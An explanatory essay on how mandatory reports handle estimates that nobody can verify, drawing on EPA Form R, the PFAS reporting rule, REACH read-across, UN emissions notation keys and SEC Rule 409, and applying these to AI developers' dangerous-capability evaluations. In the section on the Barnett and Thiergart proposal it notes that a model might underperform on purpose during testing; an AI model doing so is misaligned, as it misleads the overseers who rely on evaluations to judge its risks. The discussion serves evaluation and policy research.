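# Unverified Self-Assessments in Mandatory Reporting Where Test Data Are Scarce

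## Why some mandatory reports contain answers nobody can check

Many laws require companies to report a quantity or a risk that they have never measured and perhaps cannot measure. One common example is Section 5.1 of Form R, the form that US factories send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year for each listed toxic chemical they handle in bulk. There the factory enters how many pounds of the chemical escaped into the air other than through a stack, vent or duct. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) lists the releases to include: leaks from valves, pump seals, flanges and open-ended lines; evaporation from ponds and spills; and whatever drifts out through the building's ventilation. These releases don't all pass through a single pipe, so there is no obvious place to put a meter.

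The factory still has to answer. It may tick "NA", for "not applicable", on this line only if nothing it does could cause such emissions, and the instructions generally rule that answer out for volatile organic compounds, which evaporate easily. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Toxic chemical release forms* lets a company use data it already has or, if it has none, "reasonable estimates", and it requires no monitoring beyond what other laws demand. So somebody at the plant works out a number, and a senior manager certifies it as a reasonable estimate. The number then goes into the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which more than 20,000 facilities report each year, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025).

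Regulators of chemicals, banks and emissions have had to decide for decades what a company must report when it lacks adequate data. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers of advanced AI models report on whether their own products could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and their data are also limited.

### What an answer can rest on

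A self-assessment is a statement about a product's properties or risks (or, on Form R, a plant's releases) made by the company that must report them. An unverified estimate is a reported value or judgement that no outside party has checked against data or repeated. Verification is that outside check or repetition. The manager's signature on Form R is useful because it makes someone answerable for the figure, but it isn't verification because it involves no outside check or repetition.

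A company can reach its answer by direct measurement, by calculation from measurements of something else, by analogy with similar cases, or by an experienced person's judgement. On EPA's Form R, a code next to each figure shows which method the facility used. The six codes fit fairly well into these four groups.

| Basis | Code | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | M1, M2 | Monitoring of the chemical itself, either continuous (M1) or periodic or random (M2) |
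| Calculated from other measurements | C | A mass balance, which compares the amount entering the equipment with the amount leaving it |
| Estimated by analogy | E1, E2 | An emission factor, meaning a typical release per unit of throughput or type of equipment, either published (E1) or specific to the site (E2) |
| Expert judgement | O | "Other", which takes in best engineering judgement and also engineering calculations |

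The choice of estimation method can matter a great deal. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 97,000 pounds in its products and sends away 2,200 pounds as waste. Using a mass balance, the plant would attribute the missing 800 pounds to leaks and evaporation. But if its purchase records are wrong by one percent, the error is 1,000 pounds, more than the estimate itself. The plant could instead multiply its 400 valves by a published factor of two pounds per valve per year. That also gives 800 pounds, but the result would be the same whether the valves were new or falling apart.

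The codes carry less information than they seem to. O covers both a published formula for evaporation and an engineer's hunch, so a reader cannot tell which one the facility used. A facility also reports only the code for the method behind the largest part of its figure. In an example from EPA, a plant works out 40% of its stack emissions from source tests, 30% by mass balance and 30% from published factors. It reports the whole figure as M2, periodic monitoring, although monitoring produced less than half of it. For most chemicals, a facility releasing under 1,000 pounds may also enter a range instead of a number. If it picks the range from 11 to 499 pounds, some of the public data tools will display 250.

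The instructions allow a facility to give monitoring as its basis only if it measured the chemical's concentration in the waste itself. Measurements of the chemical in another process stream at the plant do not qualify.

The share of register figures based on measurement varies by place. The European register uses letter codes for measured, calculated and estimated figures, and "estimated" includes expert guesses with no public reference behind them. According to *Environmental ranking of European industrial facilities by toxicity and global warming potentials* (2023), facilities in the EU's then 28 countries reported about three quarters of toxic releases as measured, with a higher share of guesses in Ireland, Italy and Malta. In Canada, figures for the organic chemicals examined in *Risk‐based prioritization of organic substances in the Canadian National Pollutant Release Inventory* (2022)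 came most often from published emission factors or engineering estimates. A code describes only the method, so even a figure coded as measured can be wrong.

### Why the data are missing

Some data are missing because lawmakers decided that they would cost too much to collect. The clause that spares factories extra monitoring is one example. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023) is another. It covers PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals found in firefighting foam, cookware, textiles and many other products. Anyone who has made or imported PFAS commercially since 2011 must report on it, but only as far as the facts are known or "reasonably ascertainable". Companies need not test their products or send their customers a new survey. EPA estimated that even this limited reporting would take industry about 11.6 million hours and cost at least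 $800 million. Requiring laboratory tests as well would presumably have cost much more.

(No reports have come in yet. EPA (2026) moved the start of reporting to January 31, 2027 at the latest. In November 2026 the National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* judged a further delay increasingly likely, and expected a narrower rule that would exempt imported goods.)

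Under the PFAS rule, a company may also have to report data that another firm holds. A car importer knows how many cars it brought in but may not know how much PFAS they contain, because its suppliers' paperwork did not always give a weight or concentration. EPA let importers report the number or weight of the whole articles instead, reasoning that this was better than receiving many forms marked "not known". Municipal waste was harder to report on because it had no labels listing its contents, and there was no standard method for finding PFAS in it during the years in question. EPA therefore exempted companies that import such waste only to dispose of or destroy it.

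Other causes lie in the harm or the product. The harm may be rare. If something goes wrong once in a million uses, ten thousand trials will miss it about 99 times in 100. The decisive test may also be dangerous or unethical. For example, researchers can't have volunteers make and release a poison gas to find out whether a set of instructions is good enough. And a new product has no history of use, so its maker has to rely on the record of an older one and hope that the two are alike. Nearly all of these problems apply to AI models. Catastrophic misuse is rare, testing for it directly would be a crime, decent substitutes for that test are slow and expensive, and new models come out every few months.

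### Unchecked and uncheckable answers

Many figures in mandatory reports could be checked, but nobody has done so. Pollution registers are an example. Facilities typically report their own figures, and researchers lack standard tools for reviewing them, as *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone* (2026) points out. The paper begins to develop such a tool. It combines the mercury emissions that US coal-fired power plants reported with separate data on the plants' activity, and calculates the emission factor that each report implies. An implausible factor would stand out, and an inspector could ask the plant to explain it.

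Other figures could once have been checked but no longer can be. An inspector with the right instruments could have measured last year's leaks last June, but the gas has since dispersed. The PFAS rule covers years back to 2011, and EPA accepts that a company may truthfully answer "not known" if a record is gone and the period for keeping it has expired. Some statements could never be checked in the ordinary sense, such as an estimate of the chance that a new product will contribute to a disaster in the next ten years. Evidence can bear on that chance, and one estimate can be much better argued than another, but no measurement made beforehand will settle it.

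A regulator can use money, access or an inspection to check a figure that nobody has verified yet. If a figure cannot be checked, outsiders can examine only the company's reasoning, and only if the company has written it down.

### Four things a rule can ask for

Rule-makers have four main options, which can be illustrated with the invented plant and its 800 pounds. They can require only an answer, in which case the plant writes "800". They can also require a derivation, so that the plant adds its 400 valves, the factor of two pounds per valve, the source of that factor, and its assumptions about the state of the valves. They can permit a "not available" entry, which the plant uses to report that it has no value to give, with or without a reason. Or they can assign a default value, such as a leak rate that regulators have deliberately set high, whenever the plant has no adequate figure of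 its own.

Real rules mix these. Form R calls for only an answer and a code of one or two characters. The PFAS rule allows "Not Known or Reasonably Ascertainable" for most items, though never for the volume produced. Form R makes a similar allowance for stormwater. A facility that discharges a chemical into a river must give the percentage that came from stormwater, but EPA tells it to tick "NA" if it has no monitoring data on its stormwater. "NA" on that line means that the plant has not measured, while on the line for air leaks it means that the plant has none.

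### What AI developers have to go on

An AI developer's equivalent of Section 5.1 is a question about dangerous capabilities, which are a model's abilities to give substantial help towards severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test for such an ability. Many developers set a capability threshold in advance, describing the level of ability they would consider intolerable without safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Developers publish their tests in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards.

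Since nobody can run the real experiment, evaluators use proxy tests, which are safe or easy to run and stand in for the outcome of interest. The easiest are automated exams, which take little time. One exam in common use when the Frontier Model Forum wrote, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covers knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest an attacker. Recruiting novices, giving them a demanding practical task with or without the model's help, and comparing how they do takes far longer, but gives better evidence about what would happen outside the test. The Forum openly acknowledges this trade-off between how easy a test is to run and how strong its evidence is.

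Developers have to infer risk from test results, and the Forum describes several ways to do so. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This is estimation by analogy, so any mistake in the judgement about the older model carries over to the new one. Alternatively, the developer can ask experts which step would defeat an amateur, perhaps one that requires hands-on laboratory skill, and test whether the model helps people get past it. The test result is a measurement, but the conclusion also depends on the experts having picked the right step. The most direct approach is to have novices work through a simulation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model. This requires no assumption about which step is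 decisive, but it still only measures success in a simulation.

A benchmark score is a good measure of exam answers, but the reader of a model report wants to know how much the model would help someone build a weapon. EPA's instructions for Form R do not count readings from a different process stream as monitoring, so a factory with comparable evidence could not enter the monitoring codes M1 or M2. By the same logic, the developer's conclusion would get an O. The score can also understate what the model can do. A model may leave a question unanswered because it lacks the knowledge or because its training makes it refuse, and the tester has to find out which. A tester who is poor at drawing out a model's abilities will also record too low a score.

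Developers are best placed to do this work, and they hold most of the evidence. They know how they trained the model and on what data, they can test versions that the public never sees, and they have the results of their internal tests. An outsider's access depends on the company. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Others let customers reach the model only through an online interface, where a refusal may hide information the model could provide. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an information deficit between industry and government, and contrast it with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

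Public accident records provide little of the missing evidence. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covers harms that deployed systems have already caused, not anticipated risks or near misses. They propose that developers report those too, along with safety test results and any evidence of dangerous capabilities, and some AI laws now require parts of this. An outsider with enough access to a model could rerun its test questions and compare the scores. But concluding from those scores that the model would be of no real use to an attacker takes judgement, and an outsider can assess that judgement only by examining the developer's reasons.

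## Requiring the reporter to state how an estimate was derived

A rule can oblige a company to hand over its reasons along with its figure. A stated derivation is the account, given with an estimate, of the data, method and assumptions that produced it. A good one also covers how far off the estimate might be and what finding would overturn it. The invented plant with its 800 pounds of leaked solvent could write something like this:

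- Data: a count of 400 valves from this year's maintenance list.
- Method: the count multiplied by a published factor of two pounds per valve per year.
- Assumptions: these valves leak about as much as the ones behind the published factor, and little solvent escapes anywhere else.
- Uncertainty: the true figure probably lies between 300 and 2,500 pounds, mainly because nobody has inspected the older valves for years.
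- Overturning finding: if a survey with a leak detector found more than 20 valves leaking badly, the plant would withdraw the figure.

Form R reduces all of this to "800" and the code E1. Only the derivation shows that nobody has looked at the older valves and that a day with a leak detector would do much to settle whether the estimate is accurate.

The last item commits the plant in advance. Without it, a manager who learned of 30 bad valves could decide afterward that they made no real difference.

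Reporters can easily write something that looks like a derivation but isn't one. A bare citation, such as "based on EPA emission factors", identifies the source of the factor but doesn't show whether it suits these valves. A generic caveat, such as "actual emissions may differ from estimates", is true of every estimate, so it doesn't help the reader judge this one.

A full replication package contains everything an outsider would need to verify an estimate by redoing the work. For a test of an AI model, that would mean the questions, the prompts, the grading software and access to the model itself. A derivation only lets a reader judge whether the argument is coherent and which parts most need checking, but it requires the company to do less work and disclose less.

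### Read-across under REACH

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has for years required companies to explain how they derived their estimates. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reviews some of these explanations and rejects many. Under REACH, which took effect in 2007, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA and supply data on its hazards, with more data due at higher tonnages. Some of the standard tests use animals, and the law allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. A company may therefore try to predict its substance's toxicity from existing tests on a similar one, a method chemists call read-across. The tested chemical is the source and the untested one is the target.

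Section 1.5 of the law's Annex XI sets the conditions. The substances must be alike enough in structure that they probably have similar properties, or properties that change in a regular pattern across a group. The predicted result must be good enough for classifying the target or assessing its risks. It must cover the main things that the skipped test would have measured, over a comparable or longer exposure. The company must also document how it got there. In practice the process runs roughly as follows:

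1. The company identifies both substances precisely, including their impurities.
2. It names the effect it wants to predict. Read-across always concerns one specific effect, as the *Guidance document on the impact of water treatment processes* explains, so a convincing case about skin irritation does nothing for fertility.
3. It puts forward a hypothesis about why the source should predict the target. Perhaps the body converts both into the same compound, or perhaps they are different compounds with the same type of effect. In a worked example on the preservative isobutyl paraben, the Nordic Council of Ministers found that its argument fitted both patterns.
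4. It supplies the source studies, along with evidence for the hypothesis, for instance on how the body absorbs and breaks down each substance.
5. If ECHA checks the dossier, its assessors identify which pattern of argument the company is using and work through a fixed list of points for that pattern. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* describes this list, the Read-Across Assessment Framework, as a structured rubric. It covers such things as structural similarity and whether the data really fill the gap.
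6. ECHA accepts the prediction or rejects it. After a rejection the company generally has to supply the standard data.

A company's argument for replacing a standard test sometimes succeeds. According to *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, two companies jointly registered N,N,4-trimethylpiperazine-1-ethylamine with results from a laboratory test on cells and read-across from a related substance, and ECHA did not ask them for animal tests of genetic damage. Another company used read-across in place of a sub-chronic toxicity study, in which animals receive repeated doses over several weeks. In December 2017 ECHA rejected its substitutes for the standard tests and told it to complete its dossier, and the company appealed.

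ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) covered 12,439 substances and found that read-across was the most common substitute for a standard test. By July 2025, companies were using read-across for 24.4% of data requirements and experiments for 31.9%, according to *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives*, a summary of ECHA's June 2026 report by the consultancy CIRS.

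ECHA often rejects the justifications it checks. *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) gives an ECHA figure of 75% for read-across arguments rejected in compliance checks. If ECHA tends to pick dossiers that already look weak, that rate overstates the problem across the whole register. The acceptance rate was higher in its published decisions on testing proposals, which companies file before running a new test. Up to August 2023, ECHA had accepted 49% of 304 read-across arguments in those decisions. According to CIRS's summary of the 2026 report, the quality of justifications still varies considerably and often falls short of the law.

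In a presentation, the EU's food safety authority, EFSA (2025), lists the usual faults as poor documentation, vague identification of the two substances, a weak hypothesis, and thin or low-quality supporting data. ECHA had made similar complaints in an earlier summary. Some of these are failures of paperwork and others are failures of reasoning, but a single rejection rate does not separate them. A rejection shows only that the company did not give ECHA adequate grounds to rely on the prediction, which may still have been right.

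The most recent enforcement figures cover every kind of missing data, not just failed read-across. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025, covering some 1,200 registrations for 196 substances, and sent 208 requests for more data. ECHA received 241 replies, some to requests from earlier years, and judged 70% sufficient.

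The requirement has force because ECHA can demand test data when an argument fails, so a registrant with a poor argument can't simply keep its estimate. ECHA reported in 2023 that it had more animal data on long-term effects than three years before, and attributed the increase mainly to requests it had made after rejecting companies' substitutes for animal tests. That is an unhappy result for a law meant to spare animals.

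### Declaring the assumptions behind AI evaluations

AI developers have no agreed standard test of catastrophic misuse to fall back on if their reasoning fails. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stiffer consequence. They start from the way developers argue for safety. A developer lists the ways its model could cause harm, designs proxy tests for them and tries to get the model to pass. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. The claim that the model lacks the capability, known as a rule-out claim, follows from the failed tests only if several premises hold.

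One premise is that the evaluators' threat models include every route to harm that matters. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify this premise for misuse by people, with help from specialists who know the field as well as an attacker would. They are more doubtful when the attacker has the resources of a state. They think the premise is harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might notice routes that no human has considered.

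The proxy tests must also be valid. Failing a proxy test rules out danger only if passing it is *necessary* for doing the dangerous thing. Suppose a developer shows that its model gives poor advice on a difficult laboratory step. If an attacker could get round that step, the poor advice proves little. A proxy test can therefore be difficult, realistic and well graded and still fail to support a rule-out claim. Justifying such a claim seems possible for human misuse if the evaluators understand the threat as well as the attacker does, but an autonomous system might succeed by some inhuman method that doesn't require the tested skill.

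Finally, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, because poor testing lowers the score. For misuse, evaluators can give themselves an advantage over attackers, for example by testing a version without safety training and fine-tuning it for the task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. For an autonomous system, the standard is higher because evaluators need to come close to the limit of what the model can do. The model might even underperform on purpose, and Barnett and Thiergart wrote that it was unclear how anyone could justify assuming successful elicitation in that case.

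A developer that uses today's tests to vouch for its next model must make further assumptions. It might assume that a milder "precursor" ability always appears before the dangerous one, and early enough in the growth of training compute for a test to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart found no rigorous way to justify either part of that assumption. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* argues that benchmark results are themselves inferences that people present as measurements, and shows that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

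Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish a list of these assumptions with a justification for each, and want outside experts to review it. Development, and some deployments, should stop if the tests reveal too much danger, if the developer supplies no list, or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to find it very probable that the assumptions hold. Developers should go on running tests whose assumptions they can't justify, but should not offer the results as evidence of safety.

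The halt is the most contestable part. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody could justify several of the assumptions when they wrote, especially those about autonomous systems. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would have had to stop work on any high-risk system whose safety case relied on those assumptions, however reassuring the test results. Someone who thinks the possible harm is catastrophic can accept that, on the grounds that an unsupported claim of safety is no reason to proceed. A critic would answer that the rule amounts to a ban and gives developers a strong motive to overstate how solid their assumptions are. Both sides could still agree on requiring the declaration. A regulator could respond to a weak declaration with something milder than a halt, such as tighter safeguards or a delay while the developer runs a better test.

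### What a derivation looks like in a model report

Barnett and Thiergart set out what a developer should justify but not how to present the justification. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups for one kind of evidence: benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

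| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attack scenario that the test bears on, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and of what type, where the answer key came from, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version it tested, which safeguards were switched on, and what it did to get the model's best performance |
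| Model performance | 3 | Typical or top scores, their margin of error, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have overturned it, how the model may improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

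Some criteria apply only to certain tests. Those on human graders, for instance, don't apply when software does the grading. For each criterion that applies, a model report earns one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider anything less than full marks on every applicable criterion a sign that outsiders don't have enough information to scrutinise the tests independently. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer who merely cites the benchmark designers' paper gets no credit for the human scores published there.

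A rule-in or rule-out threshold is a score chosen in advance to count as evidence for or against an ability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate these thresholds with an invented multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory work, on which novices with a science degree score 60%. The imaginary developer declares beforehand that a score under 60% is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering such questions is much easier than helping someone at a real bench, so a model that fails the easier task would surely fail the harder one. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and calls for further tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would probably never use.

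The falsification criterion applies the same idea to the whole conclusion by requiring the developer to describe what results would have changed it. In another invented example, a model moves up a risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions. One is that it beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer in the example sent this list to the British and American government AI institutes before testing began. For full marks, a developer must disclose whether it registered its conditions in advance like this. The requirement is sensible because a company with a product to launch has a strong incentive to play down unfavorable scores once it has seen them.

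Some details would help an attacker, such as the tricks testers used to get past a model's safeguards. A developer may leave these out of the public report without losing marks if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues call this an attestation.

STREAM grades how tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer that never compared its automated grader with human experts can still earn full marks on the criterion covering that comparison by saying so and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report on badly flawed tests can meet their standard if a reader could detect the flaws. They also state that nobody should use the grade directly to decide whether a model is safe.

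A reader might also want to know the context of the testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting it, with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. Much of this belongs in the derivation too, because "we found no dangerous capability" means something different from a team that had two days and a chat window than from one that had two months and the model without its safeguards.

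### Boilerplate, secrets and well-documented errors

Companies may learn stock wording that satisfies the rule without informing readers. There is some evidence of this even where no rule exists. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Eighteen gave justifications and acknowledged limitations, but mostly in general terms, without tying them to particular choices of method. Only 12 addressed assumptions, and none of those earned the top score for it.

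Making the questions more concrete helps. McCaslin and colleagues ask, for example, about the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They avoided asking whether a report describes how the test was developed, because almost any sentence would do as an answer. They also had five people score two real model reports with a late draft, and reworded it in response to their feedback. But when the questions are known, reporters can write to fit them. ECHA wrote its framework for assessors, yet companies came to build their read-across arguments around it, which may have improved the arguments or only made them fit the framework better. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that overly rigid reporting standards invite gaming.

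The stronger remedy for boilerplate is to have reviewers who can reject a justification. Under REACH, a company that submits a stock justification runs a real risk of having to pay for the test anyway, and the high rejection rate suggests that no standard wording reliably gets accepted. Review takes staff, though, and the 196 substances that ECHA checked in 2025 come to less than 2% of the 12,439 in its 2022 data. STREAM by itself gives no reviewer the power to reject an answer, so if a regulator required reporters to address STREAM's criteria but didn't review the answers, they would probably be boilerplate.

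A second complaint, which is partly right, is that derivations expose secrets or hazards. A published set of questions about weapons could teach someone to make them, and a published list of the threats a developer considered also reveals which ones it missed. Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, since later models may train on them and then score well from memory.

ISED handles this by varying the detail with the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more, and the developer gets the full findings, including the vulnerabilities. For a dangerous question set, the evaluators can describe how they built and validated it and perhaps add some harmless made-up examples. STREAM's attestations work in a similar way, and Barnett and Thiergart would also keep an assumption private if publishing it would alert attackers to a new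 threat. Hazard is therefore a poor reason for not writing a derivation, since access to it can be limited. The drawback is that the public has to trust the body that saw the rest. A company could also hide a weak, embarrassing assumption by labelling it hazardous. An attestation guards against that only if the third party sees the whole argument and is free to call it weak.

The objection that a well-documented estimate can still be wrong is correct. Banks have documented their internal risk models at length and still produced biased figures. The plant could describe its 400 valves perfectly and still be off by a factor of three because one flange had cracked. A thorough derivation might even make matters worse if readers mistake careful documentation for an accurate estimate.

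A stated derivation helps readers find mistakes in an estimate. An inspector who reads that little solvent escapes except through the valves knows to check the flanges. A biologist who reads that a model is harmless because it can't troubleshoot a certain technique can point out that attackers no longer need that technique. Neither could do much with an estimate given only as "800" or "low risk". Nobody can measure in advance the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. But readers can check whether the developer said what would change its mind, whether that later happened, and whether the developer then revised its assessment as promised.

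## Allowing "not available", and on what conditions

A plant manager who has no idea how much solvent leaked cannot write a good derivation. If the form accepts only a number, the manager will probably enter one anyway, and it will look like every other number in the database. A rule can avoid this by letting companies enter "not available". But that entry takes less work than an honest estimate, so companies may also use it for things they could have found out. How well the rule works therefore depends largely on what a company must do before using the entry and whether readers can tell why the value is missing.

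### What a missing value can mean

Suppose a developer enters "N/A" on the line of a model report that covers help with chemical weapons. Any of five situations could explain the entry, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each.

| Why there is no value | What may have happened | What a regulator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The model only removes noise from photographs | Nothing |
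| Not tested | The developer released the model without running the test | Ask for the test |
| Tested without a conclusion | Novices did slightly better with the model's help, but only 12 took part | Ask for a larger trial |
| Known to someone else | A government institute tested the model and kept the result to itself | Ask the institute |
| Known but withheld | The developer has the score but thinks that publishing it would help attackers | Ask to see it in confidence |

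A reader who takes "N/A" to mean "not applicable" will stop worrying about a model that nobody has tested.

Governments keep most of these cases apart when they report their greenhouse-gas emissions to the United Nations. The reporting tables have a cell for each gas from each kind of source. Under the rules that governments adopted in 2018 for the Paris Agreement, a country with no number for a cell has to enter a notation key, a short code that gives the reason. The main keys are:

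- NO, "not occurring": the activity doesn't take place in the country. A country without coal mines enters NO for methane from coal mines.
- NA, "not applicable": the activity takes place but doesn't produce this gas. Heating limestone to make cement, for example, releases carbon dioxide but no methane.
- NE, "not estimated": the activity may well take place and produce the gas, but the country hasn't worked out how much.
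- IE, "included elsewhere": the country has counted the gas under another heading. Its fuel statistics may not separate fishing boats from farms, for instance.
- C, "confidential": the country has the figure, but publishing it could reveal something secret, such as the output of the only factory of its kind.

NE is the key most open to abuse, and the rules limit its use. A country has to explain why it made no estimate. It can leave out a source as too small only if the likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. Emissions from all the sources left out for this reason must together stay under 0.1% of the total. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year, the limits are 200,000 tonnes for any one source and 400,000 for all of them. The country therefore needs a rough estimate to show that a source is small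 enough to leave out. Once it has made a proper estimate for a source, it has to keep doing so for as long as the source exists.

The keys don't cover everything in the table above. There is no key for "tested without a conclusion", because a country with a poor estimate is supposed to enter the estimate and report its uncertainty separately. There is also no key for "known to someone else", so a government whose oil companies won't share their data would presumably have to enter NE, and a reader would learn of the refusal only from the explanation.

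### Whether the option removes guesses or invites skipping

Survey designers face a similar choice about whether to offer "don't know" or "no opinion" as an answer. The usual argument for offering it is that people without an opinion will otherwise make one up. The argument against comes from the theory of satisficing, which means doing just enough to get a task over with. On this view, people who do have an opinion will sometimes pick "no opinion" to avoid working out what they think.

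Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested these two accounts in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. If the option mainly removes invented answers, leaving it out should make the data worse. People's answers should change more when researchers ask again later, and change less when researchers alter the question in a way that ought to matter. Krosnick and colleagues found no such loss of quality. The option appealed most to people who had the least schooling, answered secretly instead of aloud, or put little effort into the survey, and more people chose it on later questions. Satisficing would produce this pattern. The researchers concluded that the option may not improve the data and may lose some real opinions.

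The results apply only partly to companies. A person can often form an opinion by thinking for a few seconds, but an importer can't work out by thinking what a foreign supplier sprayed on a jacket in 2013. If the importer has to give a figure, it can only guess, and a guess in a chemicals database can mislead people for years. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for abolishing "not available" in factual reporting. They are better evidence that some people will decline to answer questions they could have answered when declining takes no effort and nobody is watching. There is no obvious reason why an overworked compliance officer would behave better. A rule can address this by requiring companies to do some work before they may answer "not available" and by making their use of that answer public.

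### What a company must do first

One US securities rule has required such work since 1947. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose a long list of facts about itself. Rule 409, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Information unknown or not reasonably available*, lets the company omit a required fact that it doesn't know and can't reasonably get, either because getting it could take unreasonable effort or expense, or because it "rests peculiarly within the knowledge of another person" who has no affiliation with the company.

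The company must then give whatever information it has on the subject, or could get without unreasonable effort, and name the sources. It must also include a statement justifying the gap. If the reason is effort or expense, the company has to show that it would be unreasonable. If someone else holds the information, the company has to state that it has no affiliation with that person and report what happened when it asked them.

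A company might lease its only factory and have to describe any contamination under it. The landlord once commissioned a soil survey but won't release it. Under Rule 409, the company could report that the site was a tannery until 1970 according to city records, that the company has no tie to the landlord, and that it requested the survey in March and the landlord refused. An investor still wouldn't know what contamination there is, but would learn more than from "N/A", namely that the site has a risky history and that the landlord has a survey it won't share.

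Rule 409 lets a company omit information that it never gathered or that someone else has, but not information that it knows and would prefer to withhold. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't define "unreasonable", so the company makes the first judgement about how much effort is too much.

EPA's 2023 rule on PFAS requires more steps. Currently, a company may enter "Not Known or Reasonably Ascertainable" only after it has searched for the information and considered an estimate. EPA counts as known or ascertainable everything the company possesses or controls, plus whatever a reasonable person in the same position might be expected to possess, control or know. In principle, a company therefore can't use unusually bad records as an excuse. The search must cover the whole organisation, not just what its managers know, and may have to include calls or emails to suppliers and customers.

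If the search turns up no measurements, the company must consider whether it can make a reasonable estimate, using the same kinds of method as on Form R. EPA gives the example of a manufacturer that has to report how many workers its customers expose to a chemical. The manufacturer has never monitored those workplaces, but it knows roughly how big they are, so it should report a range instead of entering "not known". By contrast, a company that doesn't know how anyone disposed of a chemical in a given year, and has no experience with similar chemicals, may use the "not known" entry.

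The ban on using that entry for production volume seems sensible, since a business is likely to have sales or purchase records, and EPA wants only two significant figures. Companies may ask EPA to keep many of their actual figures confidential, but they can't claim the entry itself as a trade secret, so outsiders will be able to count how often companies used it and on which questions. The survey results on secret answering suggest that this openness might also discourage companies from skipping questions they could answer.

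Where EPA expected many "not known" entries, it often asked an easier question. A company that knows its product contains a PFAS but not which one may give a generic description, as long as it makes clear that the substance is fluorinated. A laboratory supplier that makes less than 10 kilograms a year of a research chemical may use a shorter form, because it probably knows what it made and how much but little else. In both cases EPA gets imprecise information instead of a blank entry.

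A large gap remains because a company that searches its records and finds no sign that it ever imported PFAS doesn't have to file at all. EPA encourages such a company to keep a record of its search but doesn't require it. In the eventual database, companies that never imported PFAS will look the same as those that searched and couldn't tell, and those that broke the law by not searching.

### The cost of looking and finding nothing

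Searching records costs companies money even when they find nothing, and this has become the main argument against the PFAS rule. When EPA wrote the rule, it assumed that only 10% of the small importers of finished goods that searched their records would find anything to report. The other 90% would go through years of paperwork to establish that they had nothing to submit.

In November 2025, EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) proposed to exempt the companies least likely to know. The exemptions would cover all imported articles and any mixture or article with less than 0.1% PFAS. They would also cover impurities, byproducts with no commercial use, chemicals made in small quantities purely for research, and intermediates that never leave closed equipment. EPA estimated that this would save industry between 10 and 11 million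 hours and between $786 million and $843 million, of which small businesses would save at least $703 million. Those savings are close to the whole expected cost of the 2023 rule. (In November 2026 EPA gave the reduction as 3.4 million hours. That is apparently a yearly average over three years, the usual form for federal paperwork estimates.)

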